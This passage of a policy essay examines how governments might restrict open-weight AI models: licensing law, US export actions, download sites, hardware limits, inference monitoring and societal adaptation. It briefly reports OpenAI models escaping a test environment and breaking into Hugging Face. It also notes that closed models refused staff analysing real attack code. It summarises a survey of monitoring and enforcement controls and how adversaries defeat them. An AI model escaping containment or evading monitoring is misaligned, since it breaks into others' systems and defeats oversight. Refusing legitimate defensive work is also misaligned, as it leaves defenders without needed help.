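Plan A would require companies to publish their research instead of their weights. Any company with enough computing could then build a comparable model, and other countries would receive a share of the computing for joining. The AI Futures Project predicts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing. Alexander is less optimistic because a government could ban the release of weights without requiring companies to publish their research, which would concentrate power. Even if the plan worked, it would do little for private users, who need the finished weights because they can't train a comparable model on a desktop.

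### Free speech

An American licensing system would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that courts have consistently treated computer code as protected expression. If so, a rule requiring permission to publish would be a prior restraint, which blocks speech before publication, and judges would apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test.

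Weights may not count as speech, though, because they are billions of numbers that a training program produces and nobody reads, unlike the code engineers write. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the government could constrain dangerous AI, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class limits on open release as a prior restraint imposed by an agency. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. In American law, such protections usually mean clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt review by a court.

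Those conditions would suit a testing system with published standards much better than an unpublished framework. They would not affect whether the Chinese government lets its companies keep publishing models, a decision that matters most for local users and that American courts have no say in.

### Washington after Kimi K3

The American debate became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were possible. According to a source quoted by Axios, the big AI companies, or people acting for them, press the White House for a ban several times a year.

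Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not have stopped anyone from downloading Kimi K3. The list restricts what American companies may send to a foreign firm, and chip rules already cover Moonshot. Listing the company could slow its next model but would give no control over files it releases. Uren doubts that distillation explains K3's quality and cites an OpenAI executive who said the same.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government had taken no Entity List action and imposed no general ban. The response consisted of bans on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical defences at the companies whose models others were copying. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing the conversation history they send to its models, which makes it harder to extract the models'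 reasoning.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models that compares them with Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers kept buying Huawei's equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The report finds that American companies already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Its recommendations fall under five headings, including building an American alternative, sharing information about threats and "Know What Is Running".

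The comparison with Huawei is only partly apt, because network equipment needs updates and maintenance from its maker, while a model running on a company's own server needs no further contact with China. The remaining danger is hidden behaviour in the model itself, which the committee warns ordinary evaluations may miss. An inventory of the models a company runs would help, but it would contain very little about private users, who have no reason to report anything.

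A Just Security article warned in August that curbing American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. Amazon and Meta are among the few Western companies that still publish very large models, so a rule that bound only them would leave local users with nearly the same choice of strong models, almost all of them Chinese.

China may restrict new open models on its own. Uren reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting them, and thinks the government will not long tolerate powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Alexander expects a Chinese ban on releases to work and an American ban on serving the models to achieve little.

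### Closed weights and hosted access

The US government has tried twice to control models directly, and both attempts concerned closed models. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), it covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Published weights were exempt because, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Bureau judged that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".

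The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it removed 4E091, as Morrison Foerster explains, and said it had never enforced the larger rule that contained the category. So the category gives no evidence about whether export controls on weights would work.

4E091, had it survived, would have mattered to local users only if someone stole the weights of a closed model. The lag between closed and open models would then disappear immediately for anyone with enough memory to run the stolen one. This has happened on a smaller scale. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had put it on a file-sharing network. Licences can require companies to guard their weights, but a thief would ignore the licensing rules, so the developer's security matters more than the export category.

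In the second attempt, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Khawam recounts that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. The government later allowed Fable to return after Anthropic promised additional safeguards.

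The legal basis was doubtful. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, recent regulations suggest that a customer who types questions into a hosted model has not received the technology. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted new technologies from deemed-export controls because it worried about the effect on American business.

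Security professionals argued in a letter that the directive only took the best tools away from defenders, because other models, including the Chinese Kimi 2.7, had comparable abilities (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly questions whether any such measure controls the ability or just determines who can use it easily.

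The tests support the security professionals less than their letter implies. In July, Kimi K3, a newer model than the one they cited, was still far behind the strongest American models at turning known flaws into working attacks. But Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and it performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Withholding Mythos 5 could therefore have kept its level of hacking ability from outsiders for about five months.

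The episode also showed that although one letter was enough to cut off every customer of a hosted model, no letter could do the same to people running Kimi K3.1 Pro locally.

### Download sites and hosting companies

Most people get open models from a few large websites, especially Hugging Face, and a government could make those sites check identities or remove models. But a site can only act before the download finishes, which takes three hours for the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 at the average American home speed of 310 megabits a second (420 GB × 8 ÷ 0.31 gigabits a second). After that, the user no longer needs the site and can copy the file to a portable drive.

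Removing a model from Hugging Face would still deter casual users, who may not know where else to look, but not determined ones. Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, in China, and file-sharing networks have no owner whom a government could order to delete files. A removal rule would need the cooperation of China and every other country with a large download site. It would probably work better for a model that few people had copied than for one already on thousands of machines.

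Hosting companies, which run open models on their own servers and sell access, are easier to reach. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. The order would affect the many customers who use Chinese models through American companies. It would also cover misuse that requires running thousands of copies at once, which few people can do at home.

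The effect on local use could be the opposite of the one intended. A company that can no longer rent access to GLM-5.2 can download the weights and run them itself, with nobody outside the company keeping a record. Some local users are defending against attacks. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to study the attack with leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and, as Uren reports, went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

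Alexander describes a third option, in which the US tells foreign companies to block American users. In his view, they always comply. People can get around such blocks with a VPN, which hides their location, but he suggests this may matter little because only technically skilled people could run open-weight models anyway. However, running a 125-billion-parameter model on a Mac takes less technical skill than running earlier models did.

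### Computers and their memory

Plan A would leave today's phones and laptops alone, because training a frontier model on them would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the devices in the world. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to roughly double, governments could cap the number of ordinary chips and let companies trade permits to make them, which would act as a tax. Alternatively, they could let chipmakers sell unlimited numbers of consumer chips redesigned so that they can't train AI.

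Alexander answers critics who call Plan A's regulation of chips an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon" by comparing it to the way America regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories, pharmacies and doctors find the paperwork very annoying, but a month's supply costs $14 and most people never notice the system. Chip factories are fewer and larger than drug factories, so inspecting them should be easier. He expects the chip industry's regulatory burden to rise from roughly average among American industries to about the 95th percentile. He also points out that the January 2026 export rule already made exporters check their customers, and their customers' customers, without any outcry about freedom.

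Alexander's reply is convincing for Plan A because the plan calls for inspecting factories and datacentres, but it doesn't extend to a rule against running models at home. Plan A's redesign would stop chips from training AI, and a chip that can't train could still run a finished model. Enforcing a control on local inference would require monitoring what a computer was doing, because the machine performs much the same arithmetic for a language model as for other AI software, such as photo editing. That would be the kind of surveillance the critics fear, and Alexander does not defend it.

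Memory might seem an easier target because it limits which models a computer can run. Three companies, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make most of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. American rules already define advanced DRAM to restrict China's ability to make it. The definition, described in Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), covers any chip that has very small memory cells, stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or has more than 3,000 vertical connections per die.

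At a density of about 0.2 Gb/mm², 512 GB of memory takes up about 20,000 mm² of silicon, so one standard wafer could supply three of the largest Macs. A big factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. Controls on factories can keep a country from making advanced memory in bulk, but a thousand strong local machines need far too little memory for anyone to notice. They also use the same kind of chips as ordinary products. One 512 GB Mac has as much memory as 32 laptops with 16 GB each.

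A government could instead regulate finished computers, for example by requiring a licence for any with at least 256 GB of memory and memory bandwidth above 500 GB a second. The rule would cover the largest Macs, but also servers with twelve memory channels, which companies buy to run databases. A machine just under the bandwidth limit could still run Muse Spark Open at up to 20 tokens a second, or perhaps 10 in practice. Users could also link several 128 GB machines, none of which would need a licence.

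Chinese memory makers such as CXMT would have no reason to obey an American or Korean limit. No limit would affect the machines people already own, and the memory shortage of 2026 did not affect them either.

Controls on computers would therefore burden ordinary buyers the most and do the least to stop people who want to misuse a model. The case for controlling consumer chips is much stronger for training, which Plan A estimates would take a country hundreds of millions of devices.

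### Checks at the moment of use

Another approach is to control inference itself. Ansari examined twenty ways to do this and sorted them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring records what a system does, verification shows that the records are true, and enforcement limits what the system can do. Ansari's ratings of these methods are based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

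Ansari found that fifteen of the twenty controls already exist as commercial products. Providers count the tokens each customer uses, tie requests to an account, filter outputs, limit how fast a customer can send requests, and can switch off a deployment. Two of the other five could be ready within two or three years: running models inside sealed hardware that can prove which software it runs, and logging which experts an MoE model uses. Two kinds of cryptographic proof about a model's answers still need research, and nobody sells energy monitoring for individual requests.

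A mechanism is "available" in this sense if a provider sells the underlying technology, which is little evidence of how well it resists an adversary. Ansari also rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of ability with four roles: the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it. Of the 154 pairings of mechanism and adversary in which the mechanism applies, only 38 are rated "adequate". No mechanism is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, which runs its own datacentre and can report whatever it likes. Fine-tuning removes the safeguards the developer built into the model, but checks outside the model can survive.

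One person assigned these ratings. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously. The broad pattern seems reliable, but the individual scores are matters of judgement.

Ansari treats local use as outside the survey's coverage because the owner of a home computer controls the software. An MoE model running there still chooses experts for every token, so the information needed for that kind of monitoring exists, but the owner can delete the log or never create it. The owner can also remove output filters and rate limits.

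Privacy is the main objection to these checks, even at commercial providers. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring training runs. Alexander answers that companies already monitor requests. OpenAI had banned the account of a person who later killed eight people in Canada, and about a dozen employees had discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided against it. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to look for abuse, though approved customers can choose to have none kept. Plan A would require consumer services to retain no data, which would protect privacy but remove most of what an investigator could use after an attack.

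Stricter monitoring would also give people who value privacy another reason to run models at home, even if they are doing nothing wrong. Viticci, for example, moved his assistants to a Mac partly for privacy.

### Preparing the targets

Adaptation means accepting that people will run strong models privately, and using the capability lag to make a new ability less dangerous before open models have it. Software companies can search their own code for flaws with the best closed models first. Banks can stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity. Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequences customers request, as many already do, so that someone following a local model's advice still has to pass a check they don't control.

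Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, combine this kind of preparation with technical safeguards and new standards for open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) starts from the same idea but recommends a different policy, in which governments drop export controls that don't achieve their aims and keep a healthy mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely.

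The evidence from hacking is mixed. The most capable closed models have been good at defence. Mythos found hundreds of weaknesses in Firefox in the spring of 2026, months before open models came close to its ability. But GLM-5.3 built attacks from published Firefox fixes before users had the corrected versions, and no model by itself shortens the time it takes to get a fix onto millions of computers.

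Adaptation also costs money before anything has gone wrong, and voters rarely reward it. Alexander bases his position in *Open Questions On Open Weights* on this problem, arguing that politicians resist preparing for a disaster and then overreact once one happens. He is neutral about open weights and expects them to be banned eventually, but he would wait for a "first foreshock" instead of putting political effort into a ban now. This approach depends on harm growing in steps. He argues that before AI makes an anthrax attack a thousand times deadlier, it will make one twice as deadly, and governments will panic then. He adds that the median attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed nobody.

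Alexander raises the best counterargument himself, that attacks may be too rare to give a warning in time. Going from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine more doublings. If deadliness doubled every six months, that would leave about four and a half years for someone to try and fail. If it doubled every month, it would leave nine months, and a whole year can pass without a serious attempt. Nobody has measured the doubling rate. Alexander thinks AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that large hacks would alarm the public in any case.

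Alexander expected open models to become as capable as Fable and Mythos in 6 to 12 months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro already matches Mythos 5 on AISI's newer network hacking tests. A ban adopted after a serious attack would stop the release of the next model, but anyone who had already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have it.
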